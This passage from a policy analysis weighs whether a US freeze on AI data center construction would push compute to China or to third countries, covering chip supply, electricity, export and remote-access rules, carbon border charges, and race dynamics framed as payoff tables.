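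The American share is also rising. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60% to 63% of new compute in 2022–2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The United States therefore currently leads in new compute, Lacalle's preferred measure, by an even wider margin than in total compute. This doesn't answer his argument, because a freeze would cut American additions to zero, but China would start far behind.

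Estimates of the gap differ. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, says in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. That figure seems to describe the compute available for training, since Heffernan (2026) gives the same number for that in *United States vs China*.

The gap is smaller if China's share includes the chips its companies rent in other countries. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that rented computing makes up about a fifth of China's supply. If Epoch's 10% covers only chips inside China, adding the rented ones raises China's share to 12.5% and lowers the ratio from 7.2 to about 5.8.

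Nobody outside China knows the country's total compute well. Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 design) that could do the same arithmetic. ChinaTalk puts the rented chips at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies about 6 million for all of China in November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two of its writers had estimated 2.7 and 2.8 million in April. Some of the increase is real growth and some comes from a new estimation model. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

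### Electricity

China has a very large advantage in electricity. Its generating capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, up 10.9% in a year, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). The increase was about 410 GW. The United States added 53 GW in 2025, its best year since 2002, and plans to add 86 GW in 2026, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*.

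Totals like these somewhat overstate China's growth in electricity supply, because most of the new capacity is solar and wind, which produce at full power only part of the time. But by Lacalle's figures, China also commissioned 78 GW of coal plants in 2025, more than America's additions of every kind that year. The pace has since slowed. pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026) reports that solar additions fell by 54% in the first nine months of 2026, after the government changed how it prices renewable electricity. China still added about 253 GW of all kinds in those nine months, almost three times what the United States plans for the whole year.

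China also has spare generating capacity. The average power plant ran for 2,406 hours between January and October, 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025, so capacity is growing faster than use. China consumes more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but its data centers used 25% of the world's data center electricity in 2024, compared with 45% for American ones. Data centers therefore use roughly a quarter as large a share of the national electricity supply in China as in the United States.

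Electricity already limits data center construction in the United States. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., secured about 6.8 GW less generating capacity at auction for 2028–2029 than it needs for reliable supply. Developers who want to generate power on site may also face a long wait, because the manufacturer GE Vernova had 122 GW of gas equipment on order or reserved at the end of September. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centers will be about 49 GW short of power by 2028.

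### Construction times and money

Lacalle writes that a 100 MW data center takes less than twelve months to build in China, about 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. He gives no source, and satellite images of one of China's leading AI sites suggest a slower pace. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks an Inner Mongolia campus owned by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. The buildings there took about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar building at another Huawei campus took about 550 days. None of the buildings in use at Horinger draws as much as 100 MW. Huawei may have been waiting for chips to put in them, so these times don't prove that Chinese builders are slow, but they do make a general claim of under a year doubtful for AI data centers.

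Horinger has 170 MW of computing equipment. Its computing capacity is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The Chinese state plans to spend heavily, but American companies spend far more. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* describes a draft five-year plan to build a national network of data centers, paid for mainly with government debt, with at least 80% of the technology from domestic suppliers. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports a broader official forecast that includes private money. China's economic planning agency expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks in 2026–2030, or about $118 billion a year, mostly from enterprises. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected the five largest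 American cloud companies would spend $764 billion in 2026 alone and their main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion.

Lower construction and electricity costs give China only a limited advantage. A data center there costs about $6 million per megawatt to build, compared with $8 million to $12 million in the United States, and some local governments halve the electricity bill. However, the building is a small part of the cost. Horinger cost about $38 million per megawatt with its chips, so saving $4 million on construction would be about a tenth of the total. Chinese chips also do less arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much as Huawei's best chip, although the two may move similar amounts of data in and out of memory per dollar, which matters more for some work.

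### Chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, and its newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100. In total computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

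Export controls cause much of this. The Netherlands and the United States block sales to China of the most advanced circuit-printing machines, so Chinese factories can't pack transistors as densely. The tighter limit now is high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Chinese companies make very little of it. Only about 16% of this year's Huawei chips contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining third use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own expected supply of high-bandwidth memory for 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

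Huawei can make up for weak chips by linking more of them together and using more electricity. One of its systems combines 384 chips and does almost twice as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the same period, but draws about 559 kilowatts instead of 145. The extra electricity use is acceptable in China, but the approach also requires many more chips, and Huawei is short of them.

Heffernan thinks energy will decide the contest anyway, because China has the power ready and will eventually make the chips. He estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data center capacity by the end of 2026. But this arguably supports the opposite conclusion, because if China already has power and buildings for many more chips than it can make, more power plants won't give it more AI compute. China's AI growth is limited by its supply of chips,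 and America's by its supply of electricity.

The shortage also weakens Lacalle's claim that China would supply countries that America turned away. Chinese factories can meet only about 8% of domestic demand for advanced AI chips, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate that Heffernan cites. China could still sell some chips abroad for political reasons, but that would leave fewer for its own AI buildout.

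### Empty racks in western China

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that China's building spree has given it much of an edge. In 2022 China's state planner launched a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which moves data centers from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and energy. Zhang argues that the plan ran into practical problems. Chatbots, financial services and other valuable uses need quick responses, so they can't run too far from their users. Wind and solar power in the western provinces is intermittent, and storing it or sending it long distances is expensive. Local governments wanted a share of the AI boom and subsidized new sites without fully considering these problems, and many sites now run well below capacity.

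Estimates of how much capacity goes unused vary widely. Some western data centers run at 20% to 30%, according to Australian research that Heffernan cites. ChinaTalk's April estimate assumed that about 20% of China's AI chips are working at any time, but the figure came partly from conversations, and the plausible range was 10% to 30%. The official national rate for computing facilities is 71.4%, according to People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026). These figures may measure different things. The official rate is close to the 76% of racks reported as occupied in the area around Huawei's Horinger campus, and an occupied rack can hold servers that are mostly idle.

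Zhang's argument is a good reason to distrust capacity totals as a measure of China's AI strength, but a weaker reason to think China couldn't take America's place during a future freeze. Distance from users hardly matters for training a model, so a remote site in Inner Mongolia could be quite suitable. And if buildings stand empty because their owners can't get good chips, as ChinaTalk found in many cases, China could put a sudden supply of foreign chips to use faster than almost any other country. In the earlier example with scarce chips, the number of powered buildings that other countries had ready limited leakage, and China has more of these than any country except the United States.

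Zhang also sees an advantage in local opposition, because American developers who have to win over a skeptical town must show that someone will use what they build. A national freeze would lose that advantage, since it would stop useful projects along with wasteful ones. Zhang herself warns that opposition could go too far.

### If American growth stopped for two years

Suppose the United States adds no AI compute for two years, its existing data centers keep running, and China keeps growing. If g is the factor by which China's compute grows each year, then:

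American lead after n years = 7.2 ÷ gⁿ

Official figures show China's AI computing capacity growing by a factor of 2.8 in a year, from 788 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) in June 2025 (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*) to 2,185 in June 2026. Lacalle quotes the ministry's own growth rate as 146%, or a factor of 2.5. The two rates may differ because the ministry has since revised the 2025 figure. According to Epoch AI, new compute worldwide has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

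China doesn't plan to keep this up. Its target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, about 4.5 times the level of June 2026. Reaching that in four and a half years takes growth of only 40% a year. And if China could add nothing but Huawei chips at this year's rate, 880,000 H100-equivalents on top of 6 million would be growth of about 15%. (Other Chinese designers would add something to that.)

| China's yearly growth | Lead now | After 1 year | After 2 years | Years until China draws level |
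|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2.5 (recent pace) | 7.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| × 1.4 (official plan) | 7.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| × 1.15 (Huawei chips only) | 7.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 14 |

If China keeps adding compute at its recent pace, opponents of a moratorium are right to be alarmed. A two-year moratorium would eliminate nearly all of the American lead, and China would be slightly ahead if the chips it rents were counted as Chinese. Under the official plan, however, the United States would still have almost four times as much compute after the two years.

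The first row is hard to believe without American help, however. To grow from 6 million H100-equivalents to 15 million in a year, China would need 9 million more, about ten times what Huawei makes. Nvidia's output for 2026 is 23 million, and if American buyers take 78% of that, a freeze would leave about 18 million without buyers. China would need almost half of those, and an even larger number the year after.

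Even smaller sales would narrow the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a year, they would give China more compute than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. Added to Huawei's output, they would raise China's total by about 65% and cut the American lead from 7.2 times to 4.4 times in one year. For now, Beijing is holding back some of this demand to protect its domestic chip industry. It told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying H200s after Washington approved the sales in January 2026, but it might well reconsider if the United States stopped building.

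China's growth rate is therefore the assumption that matters most, and it depends mainly on how many foreign chips China can get. Changing the growth rate moves the lead after two years from 1.2 to 5.4. Raising the starting ratio from 7.2 to 16 has a smaller effect, moving that lead from 1.2 to 2.6 at the recent pace of growth.

Another assumption is that American compute stands still. That depends on whether the law lets operators replace old chips, which the federal bill leaves unclear. Nvidia says its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If American operators replaced a quarter of their capacity with Rubin chips each year, without using more power, their compute would grow to 2.1 times its old level in the first year (0.75 + 0.25 × 5.4) and 3.2 times in the second. Even if China's compute kept growing at its recent pace, the American lead after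 two years would be 3.7. Some older buildings couldn't cool such dense racks, so the real gain would be smaller. But the United States would keep much more of its lead under a freeze that permits replacement than under one that forbids it, and both would save the same amount of electricity compared with further building.

China is also well behind the United States in data center power. Lacalle expects China's data centers of all kinds to grow from 40 GW at the end of 2026 to more than 60 GW by 2030, or about 5 GW a year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that ChinaTalk cites, expects the United States to have 56 GW at the end of 2026. If both forecasts are right and count capacity in similar ways, China would still be behind, at about 50 GW, after two years in which the United States added none. Each Chinese gigawatt would also provide less computing, because Nvidia's newest racks deliver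 four to five times as much computing per kilowatt as Huawei's.

China doesn't need equal compute to have good models, though. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the difference in compute alone should put them about 13 months behind. Chinese developers make up about half the gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation helps a follower catch up more than it helps it get ahead, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

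### Where else the growth could go

If China can't get the chips, American companies under a freeze would look first to third countries. Rystad forecasts 121 GW of American additions in 2027–2030, or about 30 GW a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts a group of very large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe at almost 24 GW in total, and forecasts that these other countries will have about 11% of the world's AI compute by 2031. Most of the 24 GW would presumably be built without a freeze, so it isn't leakage. To take in even one year of lost American growth, third countries would have to more than double those plans quickly.

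The Gulf states are the most obvious candidates. They have cheap energy, a lot of capital and governments that can approve sites quickly, and Abu Dhabi announced a 5 GW campus with American partners in 2025. But they need American permission to import advanced chips, and the region has become a riskier place to put them. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could slow data center construction there and disrupt the region's investment in AI.

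Malaysia's industry took off after Singapore's halt, but developers in Johor are waiting for power. Since November 2026, exporters have also needed an American license to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments each month. An American cloud company that left Virginia could therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian one.

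Canada is probably the easiest place for American companies to move. It is close to their customers, has a lot of hydropower and has similar laws. The limit is again the grid, which is run province by province. In 2025 Alberta's grid operator limited large new users to a combined 1,200 MW until 2028, about two weeks of the American growth that Rystad expects. Mexico is also near American users, but its main data center hub, Querétaro, is short of water and transmission lines.

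India has a much bigger electricity system than either, and Google announced a site there in 2025 that is meant to reach about 1 GW. But most of India's electricity comes from coal, so a country that restricted AI to protect the climate would lose much of the benefit if the work moved there. The Nordic countries have clean electricity and cold air, but Denmark and Finland already have more applications to connect than their grids can serve. Norway has also attracted foreign users, including TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, which runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips there.

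Many countries could each take a few gigawatts, but no single one could take America's place. The lost growth would probably spread across all of them over several years, with a good part of it not built anywhere. American companies would also own much of what did move. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies have the money and the chip orders to build abroad. The United States would still lose construction work, tax revenue and some physical control over the projects that moved.

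### If another country restricted AI instead

A restriction by the European Union would have a higher leakage rate and much less effect on the race. Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI compute, by Lacalle's figures. With the elasticities used earlier (ε = 2 and η = 1), about 66% of the compute it gave up would reappear elsewhere. Most of that would likely go to the United States, which already attracts most new compute, or to European neighbors outside the EU such as Norway and Britain.

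Europeans disagree about how much they would lose by freezing data center construction. The European Commission wants to triple data center capacity so that Europe depends less on foreign technology. But the Green Web Foundation's *The Case for a Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* argues that many existing sites seem to be underused, and that American companies would dominate the new ones anyway. If so, Europe would lose less independence from a freeze than the Commission fears, since the freeze would mainly keep out foreign-owned data centers. Lacalle worries that an American freeze could leave Europe with later and more expensive AI even if Europe restricted nothing itself, because it relies on American models and data centers.

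A small state deciding whether to restrict AI has little reason to consider rivals. If a country with 1% of the world's compute stopped building data centers, most of the work would move elsewhere, and neither the United States nor China would be noticeably stronger. The country would give up local investment in return for a less crowded grid. A few small states have great influence over AI for reasons other than their data centers. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Dutch limits on large data centers do not weaken that influence.

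China would lose the most ground by restricting AI. If it froze its compute while American compute grew by 2.5 times a year, America would go from having 7.2 times as much compute as China to 18 times as much after one year and 45 times after two. China has restricted computing to save energy before, when it banned cryptocurrency mining, but it has less reason to do so now that its power plants are running fewer hours. Its companies would also find it harder than American ones to continue their work abroad. They could build data centers in Malaysia or Norway, but they would need Nvidia's chips, which come with American conditions.

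## Can a restriction stop chips and computing work from moving abroad?

The conditions on Nvidia's chips show how a country can influence AI outside its borders. A government that froze data centers at home could try similar measures to keep the displaced work from restarting elsewhere. It could block hardware exports, control who rents computing in other countries, give orders to its own companies wherever they operate, or charge for AI services from abroad. A country with no chip designers or large cloud companies can bargain only with access to its own customers.

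### The export ban in the moratorium bill

Section 4 of the U.S. Senate version of the moratorium bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" for AI to any country without comparable laws. The hardware includes semiconductors and anything that contains integrated circuits, such as computers, networking equipment and storage systems. The ban would cover only hardware meant for an AI data center or for training or running models at scale, so manufacturers could still export laptops. The bill defines an AI data center only for the freeze, so it is unclear whether the 20-megawatt threshold also applies to exports.

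The "comparable" laws are the ones that would end the American freeze, such as government approval of AI products and protection for electricity bills. A country that had them all could buy as many chips as it liked, even while the American freeze continued. A country that stopped building data centers but had none of these laws would still get no chips. No country seems to have them all today, so the ban would at first be worldwide in effect. China, for example, already makes developers register public chatbots with regulators before launch, but communities there can't veto a data center.

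A worldwide ban would do more than prevent leakage. Of every 100 units of new AI compute, about 78 now go to the United States and 22 to other countries. A freeze removes the 78, and a perfectly enforced export ban would remove most of the 22 as well. If all 22 disappeared:

leakage rate = −22 ÷ 78 = −28%

The real figure would be closer to zero, because some of the 22 units are Chinese-made chips that the ban wouldn't stop. A negative rate is a success for sponsors who want to slow AI down, but it doesn't lower American electricity bills.

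Without an export ban, a freeze could make it easier to sell chips to China. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has reviewed sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters have to certify, among other things, that there is enough supply in the United States. They could easily do so if a freeze left American buyers with nowhere to put new chips.

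### Allies, installed chips and foreign factories

The bill has no exemption for allies and no process for approving individual sales. It would treat Canada and Japan the same as China, and Microsoft couldn't send new AI servers to its own sites in Ireland. Few of these countries could quickly find a substitute for American-designed GPUs. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, found them in every foreign AI project that had published information about its GPUs.

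Much narrower rules already cause trouble for American partners. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), rules from November 2026 require new licenses for the United Arab Emirates and immediately disrupt Israeli chip designers who lack prior approval. A ban on all allies would do far more damage to countries whose help the United States needs. The Netherlands, for example, would have less reason to keep its chip-printing machines out of China if the United States cut off Dutch data centers.

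The ban would not stop most of the computing that already exists abroad. It covers shipments between foreign countries and changes of use or user within one, but a chip that already runs AI models in Norway could go on doing so for the same owner. BIS has been reluctant to shut down installed chips. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), BIS guidance from May 2026 let "bona fide" data center operators keep using theirs until further notice, without defining the term. Owners of installed chips would probably profit from the ban, since nobody nearby could add competing chips.

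Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so many never enter the United States. The United States can still restrict them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS still applies this rule to AI chips worldwide. A covered chip remains covered after it is built into a foreign server. The moratorium bill doesn't mention the rule, so the bill's effect on Taiwanese factories would depend on how the Commerce Department combined the two.

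The ban could not reach a chip made without any American technology. China makes too few chips to replace Nvidia's now, but the ban would give every other government a reason to look for alternatives. Existing controls already have this effect in China. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips. Under the bill, rich countries such as Japan and South Korea would have the same motive and more experience making advanced chips. A one-year ban would be too short to recoup the investment in a new chip industry, but the bill's ban has no end date, so it might last long enough.

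China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, partly in response (Tan, 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). The two governments later agreed to a one-year truce. China still makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defense industry needs.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

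A company can use chips in another country by renting them. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't say whether this covered renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were then regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, as data centers there bought hardware to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

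Tan gives several examples. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia signed contracts for five to seven years. Companies and lawyers generally regarded such deals as legal.

Leakage to a friendly country is therefore not necessarily harmless. If an American freeze had sent a million chips to Malaysia and Japan in 2025, Chinese companies could have rented many of them.

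The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who sends covered chips to a foreign data center needs a license if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This is BIS's measure of a chip's power, and the limit equals about 750 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting about 1,600 times that much in November.

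BIS counts separate data centers together if they share work as a single system, and it counts access through intermediaries. The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center in Thailand starts renting its existing chips to a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license. The chip seller must find out who the data center's customers are, and if the operator can't or won't say, the seller must resolve the problem before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing used to train models for the restricted companies. There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest items on a shopping site.

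WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American-run data centers are not exempt from this part of the rule. They are exempt only from the separate license requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### What the November rule has changed so far

Nvidia responded within days by telling manufacturing partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to lease computing to ByteDance, but some of its bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit. One cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a license. BIS published some guidance on 1 December, and operators who already serve large Chinese customers have until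 17 February 2027 to get permission.

The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A person with knowledge of the company's operations told Reuters that its next main model could slip to around the middle of 2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, because it couldn't find enough computing capacity in China to replace it.

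These reports rely on anonymous sources. The rule's effect is also hard to isolate, because American developers have become better at stopping Chinese companies from distilling their models. One source said this had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, before the rule took effect. The rule will affect some companies more than others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips abroad, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects China to fall further behind in the near term but to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

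Moonshot is now trying to rent more computing in Europe. The rule applies worldwide, so a large contract there would also need a license, but smaller contracts with several unconnected providers might each stay under the limit. Tan also warns that customers can hide behind shell companies and that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware. BIS says it may penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

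Part of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over rented computing. The House passed the act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but it has not become law. BIS now says its 2023 rule banned such rentals all along, which surprised many of the companies involved.

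Even if BIS enforces the rule perfectly, data centers can leave the United States. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping the use of third countries to get around limits on access to American technology. An American company that moved from Virginia to Johor could still serve almost any customer outside the embargoed countries. The rule might even make such a move easier, because American companies could take over any space and power that Chinese customers have to give up in Southeast Asia. Leakage from an American freeze could therefore rise, although China would gain less from it.

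Chinese companies could also try to rent chips inside the United States. Tan explains that export law does little to restrict such rentals, because selling a chip to an American data center is not an export. During a freeze, the Chinese companies would compete with American customers for a nearly fixed supply of chips.

### Authority over companies that operate abroad

Governments usually regulate a data center because it is on their territory. But international law also lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies in other countries. The United States and China already require their companies to hand over certain data wherever they store it. A government that capped data centers' electricity use could likewise apply the cap to every data center its companies run worldwide.

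To see how far such authority might extend, Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for data center projects and found 775 projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries. They used an AI search tool to find news reports, government announcements and industry reports, and checked every entry by hand. The data run through the third quarter of 2024 and include both planned and finished projects. Because computing capacity is public for only a few projects, the review uses their reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a stand-in.

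| Who operates the project | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but theirs are larger and account for almost half of the investment. Their share is 48% if none of the projects with an unknown operator are American, and 84% if all of them are. Chinese projects often go unreported, though, which makes the American share look higher than it is. The data also predate much of the recent growth in AI.

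Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States:

American reach = 54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%

This figure is very rough. The 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, so it may not hold for smaller ones. The 76% also measures where Congress could claim authority, which a host government might well resist. If Congress ordered Microsoft to switch off servers in Ireland that Irish hospitals use, Ireland could forbid Microsoft to comply. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries.

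Extending a restriction to companies' foreign sites would lower leakage without eliminating it. In the earlier example of a country with 75% of world capacity, foreign suppliers had the other 25%, and leakage was 33%. Suppose the country's own companies run 48% of that foreign capacity and can't expand it. Only the remaining 52%, or 13% of world capacity, can respond to the higher price:

leakage rate = (2 × 0.13) ÷ (2 × 0.13 + 1) = 21%

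Leakage would be higher if companies found ways around the restriction. An American company could sell its foreign sites or hire a local firm to run them. New companies headquartered abroad could also build what American companies are no longer allowed to.

Congress might decide to leave the foreign sites alone, because a data center that moves abroad under the same owner is a much smaller loss than one that a rival builds. Suppose Amazon moves 3 GW of its data centers from the United States to Canada. American developers can still train models there, the profits still go to Amazon's shareholders, and Washington can still tell Amazon which customers to refuse. If a Chinese company built the 3 GW in China, the United States would have none of these benefits. The host country gains some power over Amazon, since it can tax the site or cut off its electricity, as Kazakhstan did to many of its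 cryptocurrency miners. Ownership makes no difference to the climate, and it doesn't help a government that wants to slow AI down, because the same developers keep the same computing.

### A charge on imported computing

A country that prices carbon can also charge importers for the emissions from making their goods. Rochi's *Carbon Borders and Global Signals* calls the European Union's carbon border adjustment the first large-scale attempt to extend carbon pricing beyond a country's borders. It covers steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers report the emissions from producing the goods and buy certificates for them at a price tied to that of EU permits, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid. If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, EU permits cost €75 per tonne of emissions and the foreign producer has already paid €10 per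 tonne, the full charge is 2 × (75 − 10) = €130. For now, importers pay only part of this because EU producers still get some permits for free.

*The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) simulates carbon border charges using data on individual steel and aluminum plants worldwide. The two industries produce 11% of global carbon dioxide emissions. In the model, the charges reduce leakage, make domestic producers more competitive and encourage other countries to cooperate on climate policy. Poorer countries mostly avoid a disproportionate burden because their plants are not systematically dirtier than those in rich countries. Low-emission plants are also not systematically more expensive to run, so buyers can switch to them without necessarily paying more. These results may not apply to products that are harder to trace to a plant than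 steel and aluminum.

The EU's carbon border charge doesn't cover computing services. A Hungarian company that imports electricity from a coal plant in Serbia, which is outside the EU, has to pay for the emissions, but nobody pays the charge if a data center in Serbia uses the same electricity to answer questions from Hungary. The EU designed the charge for goods that compete with its own regulated factories and power stations. Customs officers can check those goods at the border, but data doesn't pass through customs.

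Collecting the money would be manageable, since many governments already make foreign companies pay sales tax on digital services. Calculating the charge would be harder:

charge = electricity used × carbon intensity × (carbon price at home − carbon price paid abroad)

A video takes far more electricity than a short text answer, so a flat charge per query would be very inaccurate. The provider would have to meter each customer's use and report which data center did the work, because the carbon intensity of electricity depends on the location and the time of day. It would also have to divide the electricity used to train a model among everyone who later uses it, many of them in other countries. Some computing would still go uncounted unless the charge also applied to goods made with the help of AI, such as a car that a foreign carmaker used AI to design.

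Even a perfectly measured carbon charge would probably be too small to keep data centers from leaving. One megawatt of computing that runs all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. If the grid is fairly dirty, emitting 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a charge of $50 per tonne comes to about $307,000. Based on the estimates in *On Energy*, that is only 2% to 4% of the cost of leaving a megawatt of installed chips without power for a year.

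A border charge also has to match something that domestic producers pay, such as a carbon price or an electricity tax. A construction freeze sets no price to match because it stops domestic developers from building at all. The government could instead ban the sale of AI services from foreign data centers built after the freeze began. This would give a large market like the United States or the EU some influence, but a cloud company could easily adapt by serving the restricting country from its older data centers and everyone else from new ones. It could keep building abroad until it ran out of older capacity.

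## Does fear of losing a race justify leaving AI unrestricted?

Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a moratorium would pause only American AI. He adds that Inner Mongolia would gladly take every megawatt that Virginia or Texas turned away.

Leamer makes two claims. The first is that the electricity demand would move to Inner Mongolia, a form of leakage. For now, most of it probably wouldn't, because China lacks the chips to fill the data centers it already has. The second is that the United States would lose ground if it stood still while China kept building, and this would happen even if no chips moved.

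Leakage, in which work moves abroad, and race dynamics between rivals can each occur without the other. Johor took in projects that Singapore had turned away, even though Singapore and Malaysia are on good terms. The two problems also have different remedies. An export ban can stop chips from following the work abroad, but a rival can still build with its own chips. If the rival promised to stop building, companies could still move to a third country.

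### Two payoff tables

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrict AI or keep building. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each country:

| | B restricts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B restricts, A gets 4 by building and 3 by restricting. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by restricting. So A builds whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, although both would have got 3 by restricting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even if A trusts B to keep a promise to restrict, A still gets more by building.

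Now lower the lone builder's payoff from 4 to 2.5:

| | B restricts | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2.5 |
| **A builds** | A gets 2.5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A still builds if B builds, but if B restricts, A now prefers to restrict too. Mutual restriction and mutual building are both stable because neither country gains by switching alone. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will help.

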